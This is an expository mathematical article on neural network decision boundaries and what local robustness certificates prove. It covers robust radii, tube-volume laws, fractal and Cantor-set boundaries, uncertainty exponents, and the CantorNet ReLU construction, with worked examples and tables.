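# The geometry of neural network decision boundaries and what local robustness tests certify

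## What does a local robustness test claim?

A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a scanned numeral with a digit, or a medical image as "benign" or "malignant". Neural networks classify ordinary inputs well, but in many of them a change too small for a person to notice can switch the label. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could exploit this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues found it independently in image classifiers and called the altered inputs adversarial examples, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees.

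A local robustness test claims that a classifier gives the same label to every point within a set distance of one input. Whether this is true depends on the position and shape of the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes.

### Scores, regions and distances

A classifying network computes a numerical score for each class, and the label is the class with the largest score. If classes tie for the largest score, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, chooses the one with the smallest index, so every input has exactly one label. All inputs with the same label form a decision region. The decision boundary is the set of inputs that have differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them.

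The simplest case has two input coordinates and two classes. Suppose class A scores 3x₁ + 4x₂ and class B always scores 5. The label is A wherever 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is zero or more, and the boundary is the line where that expression equals zero. Every two-class linear classifier uses an expression of this form, w·x + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. Here w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The Euclidean distance from an input x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. At x = (2, 1), the numerator and ‖w‖ are both 5, so the distance is 1. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.4, 0.2), reached by moving from x in the direction opposite to w.

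An input's distance from the decision boundary depends on the norm used to measure it. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a stated distance of a given one, and its shape also depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the Euclidean length, the ball around (2, 1) is a disc. Under ℓ∞, which counts only the largest change in any coordinate, it is a square, because both coordinates can change by the full distance at once. Lowering each coordinate by 5/7, about 0.71, reaches the line. The same input is therefore 1 away from a change of label in ℓ2 and 0.71 away in ℓ∞.

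The general name for this number is the robust radius: the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as

r(x) = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

where f(x) is the label of x and "inf", the infimum, is the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers. A plain minimum would not do, because a nearest input may not exist. In the example the tie rule hands the line itself to A, so inputs with label B come as close as one likes to distance 1 from (2, 1) and never get there.

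The local robustness claim at distance ε is that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. It is true when ε is smaller than r(x) and false when ε is larger. When ε = r(x), it is false if some differently labelled input lies at exactly that distance from x, and true otherwise. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) states the claim in terms of a margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The claim is then that the margin stays above zero over the whole ball. At (2, 1), taking A as the correct class, the margin is 5. A Euclidean step of length ε can lower it by at most 5ε, so it can first reach zero at ε = 1.

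### Not found, rare, or absent

Suppose someone tests the claim that the label stays A within Euclidean distance 1.1 of (2, 1). The claim is false, since the line runs at distance 1. But the line cuts off only 1.6% of the disc's area, so a tester who draws a hundred points uniformly at random from the disc will see only A about one time in five. When that happens, the tester has found no counterexample, and counterexamples are in fact rare, but the claim is still false because it rules out any counterexample in the disc.

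Failing to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists. Brau and colleagues point out that a set of test cases gives no guarantee about perturbations outside the set. One defence after another looked robust until somebody improved the attack. Even VNN-COMP, the annual competition for formal verification tools that try to prove robustness, counts an instance as robust when no tool produces a valid counterexample, including when tools merely ran out of time. The competition justifies this by assuming that the tools make no false claims. But Troxell and colleagues tested popular verifiers on instances whose true answer they could prove beforehand, and found several numerical-tolerance problems and an implementation bug.

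For some purposes, the right measure is the proportion of perturbations that change the label. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, imagine an insurer whose model turns down an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. The errors here come from measurement or data processing rather than an attacker, so the useful number is the probability that such an error flips the label. This probability can rank inputs differently from the robust radius. An input next to a thin sliver of the other class has a small radius, but its label seldom flips, while the label of an input slightly further from a broad region of the other class may flip more often under the same noise. According to *Persistent Classification* (2024),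 adversarial examples can likewise exist very close to natural inputs even though most perturbations do not produce one.

Only a proof can rule out every counterexample, because the ball contains infinitely many inputs and any of them could be one. A proof method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it also settles every claim, either by proving it or by producing a counterexample. A tool that returns "unknown" in hard cases can be sound without being complete.

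A certificate is a proved lower bound on the robust radius at one input. At (2, 1), the robust radius in ℓ2 is 1, so 1 is the largest valid certificate, 0.6 is valid but weaker, and 1.1 is invalid. *Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) sorts existing mechanisms by the kind of radius they return. Radii for linear classifiers are exact if arithmetic has no rounding error. Tools that propagate bounds through a neural network return conservative radii, and randomized methods return radii that are sound only with high probability. A complete verifier that answers yes or no for a given ε can also supply certificates through binary search for r(x).

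Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being provably robust are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody has a way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier's robustness radii can be proved exactly, but they are tiny if all its inputs sit close to the decision boundary.

### A radius for a boundary of any shape

If the classifier uses at least two labels, the radius r(x) exists at every input, whether the boundary is straight or fractal. The distances in the formula then form a non-empty set of non-negative numbers, and every such set has an infimum.

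The radius r(x) is zero exactly when x is on the boundary, because r(x) = 0 means that differently labelled inputs lie arbitrarily close to x, which is the definition of a boundary point. Everywhere else the radius is positive, though it may be very small.

The radius also changes by no more than the distance moved: |r(x) − r(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖. If x and y share a label, any x′ whose label differs from that of x also differs in label from y, and by the triangle inequality its distance from y is at most ‖x − y‖ + ‖x − x′‖. Taking x′ as close to x as possible gives r(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖ + r(x), and swapping x and y gives the other half of the bound. If x and y have different labels, each is a counterexample for the other, so both radii lie between 0 and ‖x − y‖ and differ by at most ‖x − y‖. The radius is therefore continuous even at the boundary, where the label jumps. A certificate at one input also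 guarantees a smaller radius at nearby inputs. For example, a certificate of 1 at (2, 1) guarantees a radius of at least 0.7 at every input within 0.3 of it.

The definition therefore does not require the boundary to be smooth. Regularity conditions become necessary when a theory uses more than the distance to the boundary. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) treats that distance as a field over the data, and allows measures of perturbation other than norms as well as limits on the path a perturbation may take. It explicitly requires the score function to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. The distance field must also be locally Lipschitz, and the set where the score is zero must coincide with the boundary.

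For an ordinary norm and unrestricted paths, the condition on the distance field follows from the triangle inequality. The condition on the zero set is more restrictive. For example, a score of max(0, x₁) is zero on a whole half-plane, but only the edge of that half-plane is boundary. Networks made of max(0, ·) units, known as ReLUs, can easily produce flat regions of this kind.

### Stability and correctness

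A certificate bounds the distance to a change of label but doesn't show that the label is right. If (2, 1) really belongs to class B, its certificate of 1 is still valid, even though the classifier is wrong at (2, 1) and assigns the same label throughout the disc. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the moment of prediction, and Brau and colleagues see no current method that comes close to this.

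Cullen and colleagues apply this point to security. Papers usually present a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the input is clean. For instance, the example classifier labels (1.1, −0.2) as B with a Euclidean radius of 0.5. An attacker who shifts this input by 1.5 can reach (2, 1), which has label A and a larger radius of 1. Attacked inputs may well tend to be close to a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues regard that as a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. Their extreme case is a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence everywhere, which is useless even though it certifies every input.

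A certificate of 0.5 guarantees only that an attacker who moves the original input by less than 0.5 cannot change its label. The label may still be wrong, so evaluations usually combine correctness and robustness. Robust accuracy at ε is the probability that the classifier labels a random input correctly and keeps that label throughout the ε-ball around it.

### Local and global robustness

No classifier with more than one label on a connected input space, such as a square or the whole plane, is robust at every input, however many inputs are certified. On a straight line from an input labelled A to one labelled B, there is a furthest point before which every input has label A. Inputs with label A and inputs with some other label both lie arbitrarily close to this point, so its radius is zero.

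*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes essentially this argument and illustrates it with a one-feature linear classifier trained on five points, at 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The classifier's label switches at 0.6946. The closest training point is 0.7, so testing only the training points would show robustness for every ε below 0.0054. At 0.6946, however, robustness fails for every positive ε. Izza and Marques-Silva also used a solver to search 13 binarized image classifiers, which are networks restricted to a few weight and activation values, for two inputs with different labels that were as close together as the discrete input grid allows. The solver found a pair for every network under both distance measures, and 22 of the 26 searches finished within six seconds. The search allowed any inputs, including ones that don't look like real images.

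Izza and Marques-Silva go too far when they conclude from this that competition findings that a network is robust are "necessarily incorrect" and that certification is futile. Their proposition establishes that some input has radius zero, but the radius at (2, 1) is still exactly 1. An input of radius zero is also not a fault in itself, since a perfect classifier has such inputs wherever two true classes meet.

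The argument does show that certifying a sample of inputs is not enough to certify all inputs. Restricting attention to likely inputs only partly fixes this. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that an estimated distribution may be wrong, and that strange inputs can still occur even if they are improbable. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) later settled on a milder version of the argument, in which tools can decide local robustness correctly but not global robustness, so one can validate a model only against a chosen set of test cases. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers would like to know about every relevant ball but usually settle for the balls around a test set.

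A global guarantee is possible if the classifier can abstain. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already noted that no useful model is locally robust everywhere, and they added an extra output for abstaining. They call a model globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels, not counting abstentions. The linear example meets this requirement if it abstains on a strip of width ε centred on the line. A model that always abstains also meets it, so the requirement means little unless accuracy is reported too.

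*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares only pairs of inputs on which the network is confident in both predictions. Its tool handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, compared with 15 ReLUs for the previous best, whereas local robustness verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters. Both global and local verification leave some inputs without a guarantee, and the decision boundary runs among those inputs.

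Only the formula |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ has so far required a flat boundary. Trained networks have no such formula, so r(x) has to be found indirectly, with methods that may add assumptions the definition does not contain. For example, a search that follows the slope of the scores works only if the slope leads towards a change of label. The next question is which of these methods implicitly assume a smooth boundary.

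## How does an irregular boundary change the distance to it?

Every input x has a robust radius r(x), however irregular the boundary is, but the irregularity changes how many inputs have a small one. Let F(ε) be the probability that a randomly drawn input has a radius of at most ε. No sound method can certify a radius larger than ε at such an input, so even a perfect verifier can certify a radius larger than ε for at most a fraction 1 − F(ε) of inputs.

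The distance r(x) from x to the nearest differently labelled input is also the distance from x to the boundary. A straight line from x to a differently labelled input must cross the boundary, so the boundary is no further away than the nearest such input. It is no nearer either, because every boundary point has inputs with a label other than x's arbitrarily close to it. If inputs are spread evenly over a region, F(ε) is therefore the volume of the layer reaching ε to each side of the boundary, which geometers call a tube, divided by the volume of the region.

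### Smooth boundaries

The tube of points within ε of a straight line of length L in the plane is a strip 2ε wide, with area 2εL if one ignores the ends. Around a circle of radius R, the tube is a ring with area π(R + ε)² − π(R − ε)² = 4πRε, which is exactly 2ε times the circumference. Around a sphere of radius R, it is the shell between radii R − ε and R + ε. Its volume is 2ε · 4πR² + (8π/3)ε³, which is 2ε times the surface area plus a correction. With R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 2.51 and the correction is only 0.008.

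Jakob Steiner found formulas of this kind for convex bodies in 1840, and Hermann Weyl extended them to smooth surfaces in any number of dimensions in 1939. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, apply Weyl's formula to classifiers. For a boundary surface it reduces to

V(ε) = 2ε (k₀ + k₂ε²/3 + k₄ε⁴/15 + …),

where k₀ is the surface's area (its length, if the inputs have two coordinates) and the other coefficients depend on its curvature. For small ε only the first term matters, so halving ε halves the tube.

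The coefficients are intrinsic, meaning they depend only on distances measured within the surface. Rolling a flat sheet into part of a cylinder leaves them unchanged. According to *Convergence of the Reach for a Sequence of Gaussian-Embedded Manifolds* (2015), Weyl thought proving this was the only part of the work beyond a calculus student. The formula holds only while ε is below the surface's reach, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle's reach is its radius, R. Once ε exceeds R, the ring has closed up into a disc and the ring formula no longer applies.

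The smoothness of a boundary determines how fast the tube around it shrinks as ε decreases, but not how large the tube is. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) compares one disc of radius R with N smaller discs of the same total area. The small discs have a total perimeter of 2πR√N, so replacing one disc with 10,000 makes the boundary 100 times longer. For small enough ε, F(ε) is also 100 times larger, but it still halves whenever ε halves.

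Real data are rarely spread evenly. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) proves that the share of data within ε of the boundary is still a constant times ε, with an error of order ε². The proof assumes that the boundary is bounded and has continuous curvature, and that the data density near it is smooth and stays above some positive value. The constant is larger when the boundary runs through denser data.

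Lezeau and Lotz (2026), in *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks*, prove the linear law for networks built from smooth units such as tanh, whose derivative, 1 − tanh², is a polynomial in tanh itself. They assume that the difference between two scores has a non-zero slope wherever it equals zero, which rules out whole regions where the two scores are tied. If inputs come from a ball of radius ρ, the share of them within ε of the boundary is at most a constant times ε/ρ.

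For a sigmoid network with h hidden units, that constant contains the factor 2^(h(h−1)/2), which is already about 35 trillion for ten units. The bound on the probability therefore stays above 1, and is uninformative, until ε is tiny. For a single hidden layer of w units with rational first-layer weights, Lezeau and Lotz replace this factor with one that grows as w^n, where n is the number of input coordinates. This is a large improvement when n is small, but w^n is still enormous for images, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

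Burfitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at corners, and they note that explicit tube formulas are harder to obtain there. In the plane, a rough bound follows from the area of the tube around one straight edge, which is 2ε times the edge's length plus πε² for the rounded ends. A boundary with k edges and total length L therefore has a tube of area at most 2εL + kπε². The first term dominates only when ε is well below the average edge length. At larger ε, a boundary made of many short edges need not look smooth.

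### Counting boxes

To state a more general law, we need a measure of size that works for any boundary. We can divide the input region into boxes of side ε and count those that touch the boundary. If the count grows as ε^(−D) when ε shrinks, D is the boundary's box-counting dimension, which need not be a whole number. A line across the unit square touches roughly 1/ε boxes, so it has D = 1, while a set that fills the square touches all 1/ε² of them and has D = 2.

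The volume of the tube follows from the count. In d dimensions each box has volume ε^d, so the touched boxes have a total volume proportional to ε^d · ε^(−D) = ε^(d−D). Every input within ε of the boundary lies in a touched box or in one next to it. Conversely, every input in a touched box is within √d · ε of the boundary. The tube and the touched boxes therefore have the same volume up to a constant factor, and

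F(ε) ~ ε^α, with α = d − D.

A smooth boundary has D = d − 1, which gives α = 1 and the linear law again. A fractal boundary has a larger D, so α is smaller and the share shrinks more slowly.

Grebogi, McDonald, Ott and Yorke (1983) introduced this exponent for dynamical systems that can settle into more than one final state. If the starting point is known only to within ε, F(ε) is the share of starting points whose final state is uncertain, so α is called the uncertainty exponent. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in such systems.

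The law carries over to classifiers because its derivation uses only the geometry of the boundary. Changing the norm doesn't affect α, since any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor.

If each of two classes completely fills some region of nonzero volume, the boundary between them has D of at least d − 1, and α lies between 0 and 1. α can exceed 1 when one class is extremely thin. For example, if a single point of the plane has label B and everything else has label A, the tube is a disc of area πε², so α = 2. Daza and colleagues also report exponents above 1 for sets resembling scattered dust.

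### A Cantor set as boundary

The middle-thirds Cantor set allows an exact calculation. It is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the open middle third of every remaining interval, again and again without end. The first step removes the points between 1/3 and 2/3, and the second removes the middle third of each of the two intervals left. The set contains the endpoints of every gap and uncountably many other points, such as 1/4.

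After n steps, 2^n intervals of length 3^(−n) remain. Their total length is (2/3)^n, which tends to zero, so the set has zero length. Covering the set with intervals of length 3^(−n) takes 2^n of them, so D = ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.631. *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009) reports the same value. On a line d = 1, so α is about 0.369.

The Cantor set becomes a decision boundary if the gaps removed at odd-numbered steps have label A and those removed at even-numbered steps have label B. The points of the Cantor set can all have label A. Class A then covers 60% of the interval and class B 40%. The label is constant inside each gap, so no point there is on the boundary. But each point of the Cantor set lies in ever shorter surviving intervals, and each of these contains gaps from all later steps, so both labels occur arbitrarily close to the point.

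Take ε = 3^(−n)/2. A gap removed at step n or later is at most 2ε long, so every point in it is within ε of an end. These gaps have a total length of (2/3)^(n−1). In each of the 2^(n−1) − 1 longer gaps, only a stretch of length ε at either end is that close, which adds 3^(−n) per gap. Since the set itself has no length, the sum is

F(ε) = (2/3)^(n−1) + (2^(n−1) − 1) · 3^(−n) = (4/3)(2/3)^(n−1) − 3^(−n).

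The table compares this share with that of a classifier whose label changes only once, in the middle of the interval.

| n | ε | Share within ε, Cantor boundary | Share within ε, single boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 78% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 26% | 0.41% |
| 10 | 0.0000085 | 3.5% | 0.0017% |
| 15 | 0.000000035 | 0.46% | 0.000007% |

At ε of about 0.002, roughly a quarter of all inputs have a counterexample within that distance, compared with one in 240 for the single-point boundary. Daza and colleagues point out that better measurement helps surprisingly little when a boundary is fractal. Here, halving ε lowers the share by only about 23%. Cutting the share tenfold requires an ε about 500 times smaller, compared with 10 times smaller for a smooth boundary.

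Adding input coordinates that the classifier ignores changes none of these numbers. In the unit square, applying the same rule to the first coordinate turns each boundary point into a vertical line. D and d both rise by one, so α remains 0.369.

Other fractals, such as the Koch curve, are less severe. The Koch curve is a continuous curve in the plane, built by repeatedly placing a triangular bump on the middle third of every segment. Its dimension is 1.262 and its α is 0.738, so cutting the fraction of points within ε of the curve tenfold requires an ε about 23 times smaller.

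### When the boundary has volume

As ε goes to zero, the tube shrinks to the boundary. F(ε) therefore tends to the share of inputs that lie exactly on the boundary, where the radius is zero. For the middle-thirds Cantor set this share is zero, so an input drawn at random has a positive radius with probability 1, though the radius may be very small.

The limit can also be positive. Aguirre and colleagues describe a variant in which step k removes only a middle piece of length 1/4^k from each remaining interval. The removed lengths are 1/4, 2/16, 4/64, and so on, which add up to 1/2, so the set that remains has length 1/2 even though it contains no interval. Sets like this are called fat Cantor sets or, more generally, fat fractals.

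If the gaps are labeled as before, the set is again the boundary, and the same kind of sum gives F(ε) = 1/2 + (3/2) · 2^(−n) − 4^(−n) at ε = 4^(−n)/2. The share of inputs within ε of the boundary is 54.6% for n = 5, where ε is about 0.0005, and 50.1% for n = 10. It never falls below half, however small ε is, because half of all inputs lie on the boundary itself, where no verifier can certify a radius above zero.

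The box-counting dimension of this boundary is 1, the same as the whole interval's, so α is zero and does not describe how the tube shrinks. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1985) therefore introduced an exterior dimension for fat fractals, based on the part of the tube outside the set. For this boundary, that part shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε.

Random perturbations would give a tester little sign that the radius is exactly zero. Every point in the fat Cantor set has label A. By Lebesgue's density theorem, if the tester picks one of these points at random, then with probability 1 the set fills nearly all of any sufficiently short interval around it. A small enough random perturbation is therefore very likely to leave the label at A, even though inputs with label B are arbitrarily close.

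### When the boundary is everywhere

In the most extreme case every input lies on the boundary. This happens when each class is dense, meaning that every ball, however small, contains some of its members. Szegedy and colleagues once suggested that adversarial examples might be dense in this sense. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea into an explicit classifier for telling positive numbers from negative ones:

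- a number gets the label "+" if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational;
- it gets the label "−" if it is a negative irrational or a positive rational.

The rule doesn't label zero, and either label will do. A real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier will almost surely label every point in a random test set correctly. But every irrational number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and vice versa, so the robust radius is zero everywhere.

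The number √2 correctly gets the label "+". Cutting its decimal expansion off at 1.4142 moves it by less than 0.000014 and produces a rational number, which has the label "−". If someone tests whether the label stays the same within 0.1 of √2 by drawing a million random numbers from that range, then with probability 1 all of them are irrational and get the label "+". No larger sample would help, because the counterexamples have a total length of zero. In the disc around (2, 1), counterexamples filled 1.6% of the area, so a larger sample would soon have found one.

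Tanay and Griffin question why a deep network would learn such a strange rule, and they don't offer it as a model of real networks. Their own explanation of adversarial examples is that an ordinary flat boundary lies close to the data.

Dynamical systems supply dense classes of a different kind. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to one particular final state. It is riddled if every point in it has pieces of another basin arbitrarily close by. If this is true in both directions, the basins are intermingled. Pereira, Camargo and colleagues (2008), in *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction*, study a model of two competing species of flour beetle. In experiments one species always died out, but which one depended very sensitively on the starting conditions. In the model the total population x varies chaotically, while the first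 species' share y follows

y(n+1) = y(n) + κ y(n)(1 − y(n)) cos(3πx(n)),

where n counts generations and κ is the strength of competition. The cosine pushes y sometimes up and sometimes down, until it settles at 0 or at 1. Simulations show each outcome's starting points scattered among the other's at ever smaller scales.

Unlike the rational numbers, these pieces have volume, so random sampling can find them. How quickly it finds them depends on the proportions in which the outcomes mix. Daza and colleagues measure this mixing with basin entropy, the average over small balls of −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the proportion of a ball that leads to outcome i. They compare two riddled systems, both with α = 0. A driven pendulum has an entropy of about ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. Its outcomes are mixed about evenly in every small ball, so a few random samples would reveal both. The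 other system has an entropy of about 0.4, so one outcome tends to dominate locally and the other takes more samples to find.

Finding α = 0 is not enough to establish riddling in general, although Daza and colleagues treat it as sufficient evidence. The fat Cantor boundary also has α = 0, yet half of its inputs have a positive radius.

### Open and closed balls

The local robustness claim covers a closed ball, which includes the inputs at distance exactly ε. If the claim instead covered an open ball, which excludes those inputs, it would be true if and only if ε ≤ r(x). The two versions can differ only when ε = r(x).

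In the linear example of the previous section, the point (0.8, −0.6) has label B and is at Euclidean distance 1 from the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, whose points have label A. The nearest point on the line is (1.4, 0.2), which is in the closed ball of radius 1 but not the open one, so the claim at ε = 1 is true for the open ball and false for the closed one.

Using open balls to test robustness affects whether one can assign a probability to failure. Probability theory ordinarily assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Let S be the set of inputs with label B. An input with label A fails the open-ball test if it lies in an open ball of radius ε around a member of S. Any union of open balls is open, so the inputs within reach of S form a Borel set however irregular S is.

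A union of uncountably many closed balls need not be Borel. An input x is within reach of S if x + h is in S for some shift h of length at most ε. If S is Borel, the set of such pairs (x, h) is Borel too. The inputs within reach of S are the projection of this set onto x, and the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) cites examples of two measurable sets that produce a non-measurable set when you add every member of one to every member of the other. Enlarging S by a closed ball is an operation of this type.

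There are two usual remedies. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) uses open balls. Awasthi and colleagues keep closed balls but allow a larger family of sets, those to which every finite Borel measure assigns a value once subsets of measure-zero sets also count as having measure zero. They prove that enlarging a set in this family by a closed ball gives another set in the family, so one can repeat the operation. Measurability is easy to get wrong here, and their corrected version fixes an error about it in the paper they first published.

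If the data have a density, the probability of failure is the same for open and closed balls. Suppose x has radius exactly ε and b is its nearest boundary point. Every input in the open ball of radius ε around b has a radius below ε, and x lies on the surface of that ball. Inputs with smaller radii therefore fill at least a fixed fraction of every small enough ball around x. By the Lebesgue density theorem, the set of inputs with radius exactly ε then has zero volume, and so zero probability. The choice of ball can matter when the data lie on a thinner set. If every input in the linear example lay on the line through (0.8, −0.6) parallel to the boundary, the claim at ε = 1 would hold for all of them with open balls and for none with closed ones.

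Networks with continuous scores avoid the measurability problem. Each of their decision regions is a countable union of closed, bounded sets, even with a tie rule. Enlarging a closed, bounded set by a closed ball gives another closed, bounded set, so the inputs within the ball's radius of a differently labelled point form a Borel set.

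## Can a neural network have a fractal-like boundary?

Building the Cantor boundary takes infinitely many steps, but a neural network has a fixed number of units, so a ReLU network cannot have a truly fractal boundary. A deep ReLU network can still approximate a fractal down to very small scales with few units.

### Finitely many flat pieces

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we fix the on/off state of every neuron, only weighted sums remain, so each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share one on/off pattern an activation region, and prove that every such region is convex. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N regions, because there are 2^N possible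 patterns.

Inside one region, the difference between two scores is linear, so the inputs where the scores tie normally form a flat piece, which is a line segment in the plane or part of a hyperplane in higher dimensions. If the scores tie throughout a region, the tie rule gives the whole region one label, and the boundary can only run along the region's edges, which are also flat. The boundary therefore consists of finitely many flat pieces. Unless a class is degenerately thin, such as a single point, the boundary's box-counting dimension is d − 1, and the share of inputs within ε of the boundary shrinks in proportion to ε once ε is small enough.

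"Eventually" can mean at a very small ε, because a network can have very many pieces. Along a straight line through the input space, each neuron in the first layer switches at most once, so w neurons produce at most w + 1 linear pieces. A neuron in the second layer can switch once on each of those pieces, so the counts multiply from layer to layer. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove the resulting bound in *Expressivity Saturation*, which is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) pieces for layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L neurons. The bound is 97 for 96 neurons in a single layer and 35,937 for the same neurons in three layers of 32.

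### How depth copies a pattern

A network must fold its input space to get close to such numbers. Suppose a layer computes a triangle function, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. The layer maps two inputs at equal distances from the middle to the same number, so every later layer gives them the same output. Any pattern the later layers produce over the unit interval therefore appears twice in the input space, once as a mirror image.

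Each further triangle layer doubles the number of copies. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) cites a construction by Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with 2^k teeth from 3k + 4 neurons. Montúfar and colleagues used folding in several dimensions in 2014. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates their result for a network with n₀ inputs and n neurons per layer. Each extra layer can multiply the number of regions by p^(n₀), where p is n/n₀ rounded down. With two inputs and eight neurons per layer, that is a factor of 16.

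### Building CantorNet

Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser (2024), in *CantorNet*, use folding to draw a boundary based on the Cantor set. They start from the function

A(x) = max(−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2),

which falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/3, stays at 0 until x = 2/3, and climbs back to 1 at x = 1. It stretches each outer third onto the whole unit interval, reversing the left one, and collapses the middle third to 0.

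Applying A to its own output gives A^(2). Since A(0) = 1 and A(1) = 1, A^(2) equals 1 on the middle third, and the value there stays 1 under further applications of A. On each outer third, A^(2) is a copy of A at a third of the width, so it is zero on the intervals from 1/9 to 2/9 and from 7/9 to 8/9. A^(3) equals 1 on these two intervals and is zero on four intervals of length 1/27. In general, A^(k) is zero exactly on the 2^(k−1) middle thirds that the Cantor construction removes at step k.

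The classifier works on the unit square. An input (x, y) has the label "inset" if

y ≤ (A^(k)(x) + 1)/2

and the label "outset" if it lies above that curve. Halving A^(k) and shifting it keeps the curve between heights 1/2 and 1.

The digits of x in base 3 determine where an input lies relative to the curve. The first digit is 0, 1 or 2 according to whether x is in the left, middle or right third. On the right third, A deletes the leading 2. On the left third, it deletes the leading 0 and swaps all remaining 0s and 2s. The swap leaves every 1 alone, so each application of A brings the first 1 a place nearer to the front. Leaving aside the endpoints of the intervals, which have two expansions, there are three cases:

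- if the first 1 is in place k, the curve above x is at its lowest, 1/2;
- if it comes earlier, the curve is at 1 and the label is inset at every height;
- if the first k digits contain no 1, x lies under a sloping part of the curve.

### Two networks with one boundary

The first of the two equivalent CantorNets follows the recursion. Three neurons compute max(0, 1 − 3x), max(0, 3x − 2) and max(0, y). A fourth adds the first two results to obtain A(x), and a fifth passes y along. The network repeats these five neurons k times, with the same weights each time, to compute A^(k)(x), so it has 5k neurons in total. Its output, y − A^(k)(x)/2 − 1/2, is positive exactly on the outset.

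The second network builds the inset from convex shapes: the half of the square below y = 1/2, a sliver at the left edge, another at the right edge, and a block between each pair of neighbouring dents in the curve. (Lewandowski and colleagues call the blocks dents, and their general formula lists one block too many.) There are 2^(k−1) − 1 blocks, and each requires three linear inequalities, so this network needs on the order of 2^k neurons.

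Both networks label each input the same way, so each input has the same robust radius in both. If a test does better on one network, the difference must come from how the network computes the boundary.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of neurons in any equivalent ReLU network must grow at least linearly with k. Counting linear pieces leads to the same conclusion. The horizontal line y = 3/4 crosses 2^(k−1) dents, and the score has to rise above zero and come back down in each of them, which takes at least 2^k pieces. N neurons produce at most 2^N pieces along a line, so N must be at least k. With a single hidden layer, the w + 1 limit requires at least 2^k − 1 neurons, which is 1,023 at k = 10, compared with 50 in the recursive network.

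### The geometry of the dents

*CantorNet* gives the formula for the curve but not the measurements below, which follow from it by elementary geometry. For k of 2 or more, the curve runs along the top edge of the square except at 2^(k−1) separate dents. Each dent is 3·3^(−k) wide at the top and 3^(−k) wide at the bottom, so it is 2·3^(−k) wide at mid-height. It is 1/2 deep, which gives it an area of 3^(−k). The outset consists of these dents alone, and its total area is

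2^(k−1) · 3^(−k) = (1/2)(2/3)^k.

The decision boundary consists of the dents' walls and floors. It excludes the stretches along the top edge, since the square contains nothing above them. Each dent has two walls slightly longer than 1/2 and a floor of length 3^(−k), so the boundary's total length is roughly 2^(k−1).

| k | Neurons (recursive network) | Dents | Width at mid-height | Share of square labelled outset | Boundary length | ℓ∞ radius at (1/2, 3/4) |
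|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.222 | 22.2% | 2.27 | 0.1818 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 0.074 | 14.8% | 4.16 | 0.1724 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 0.0082 | 6.6% | 16.1 | 0.1673 |
| 10 | 50 | 512 | 0.000034 | 0.87% | 512 | 0.1667 |

As k grows, the outset nearly vanishes while the boundary gets longer without limit.

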